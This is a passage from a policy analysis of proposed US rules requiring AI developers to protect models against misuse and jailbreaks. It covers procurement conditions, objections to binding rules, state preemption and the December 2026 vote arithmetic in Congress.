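Mitch and colleagues found that effective systems combine capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and penalties or lost benefits for those who fail to comply. If any of these is weak, companies leave more gaps in their security. American rules on misuse still lack clear requirements, so better auditors and bigger fines would mostly enforce whatever standards the companies wrote for themselves.

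Conditions on government purchasing could be a useful middle course between voluntary safeguards and binding rules. Officials could refuse to buy from a developer whose safeguards fail a test, without needing the authority to regulate the whole market. But a developer with little federal business could ignore the condition, and Mitch and colleagues expect that very strict requirements would discourage companies from taking part.

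### Objections to binding rules

Strict rules favour companies that can afford to comply, as Mitch and colleagues acknowledge, and small developers already pay more per customer for safeguards. The Great American AI Act would avoid this problem by covering only developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Washington Examiner. But a small company could then release a capable, poorly protected model that attackers could use, and the rules wouldn't apply to it. A threshold based on what a model can do would cover such models, and the government could offer small companies free testing to reduce the burden.

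Rules also go out of date. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* notes that the Frontier Model Forum's draft jailbreak scale has a moving baseline, so a score of zero may mean something different in 2028 than in 2026. A law could also use a moving baseline, or let a regulator update the standard, as Australia plans to do. Developers would then have less certainty, since a safeguard that was legal when they built it might later fall short.

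Foreign and open-weight models are a more serious difficulty. American rules can't make a Chinese developer protect its model, and they could slow American companies while Chinese competitors face no similar rules. The White House review reportedly covers only the top models from American developers. Gottheimer has also introduced a bill to keep Chinese open-weight models off government devices. The bill might protect officials who would otherwise use these models, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from downloading one.

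Rules for American developers can still delay misuse while American models are ahead of foreign ones, and a rule requiring approval before release could cover American open-weight models. But a rule that heavily burdens honest users is harder to justify for abilities that foreign models already have than for new ones.

Companies also fear having to follow dozens of different laws. Writing for the Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework will help only if it replaces the states' rules, because a patchwork of laws is costly and confusing. The draft Great American AI Act would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies want federal law to set only a floor, so that Congress does not replace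 strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Companies have a good case for a single testing procedure, but that doesn't require banning stricter state rules, since states could set higher pass marks on the same test.

### The position in Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring misuse safeguards of any particular strength. Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate in the November elections, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They take control in January.

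Those majorities are not large enough to pass a law alone. A bill needs 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, as Wiblin explains in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. Even if every Democrat votes in favour, they will need four Republican senators to pass a bill, and eleven Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives to override a veto. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that President Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

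Some Republicans may cooperate. Senator Ted Cruz told reporters that he hopes both parties can find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But in the House, Lori Trahan, a Democrat, may go ahead without Jay Obernolte, her Republican co-author on the FRONTIER Act. She is rewriting the bill so that it overrides only weaker state laws and requires more incident reports, and he had not agreed to the changes by 1 December.

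Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, wants mandatory safety standards, continuous independent testing and accountability for developers (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*). A bill from Bernie Sanders would go much further, making companies suspend work on advanced AI until regulators set safety requirements, and permanently banning systems that surpass humans at most tasks, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

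Wiblin thinks the measures most likely to override a veto include whistleblower protection, compulsory incident reports and emergency shutdown systems. These could expose a company that neglects its safeguards, or stop a model after something has gone wrong, but none would require a developer to make its model harder to jailbreak.
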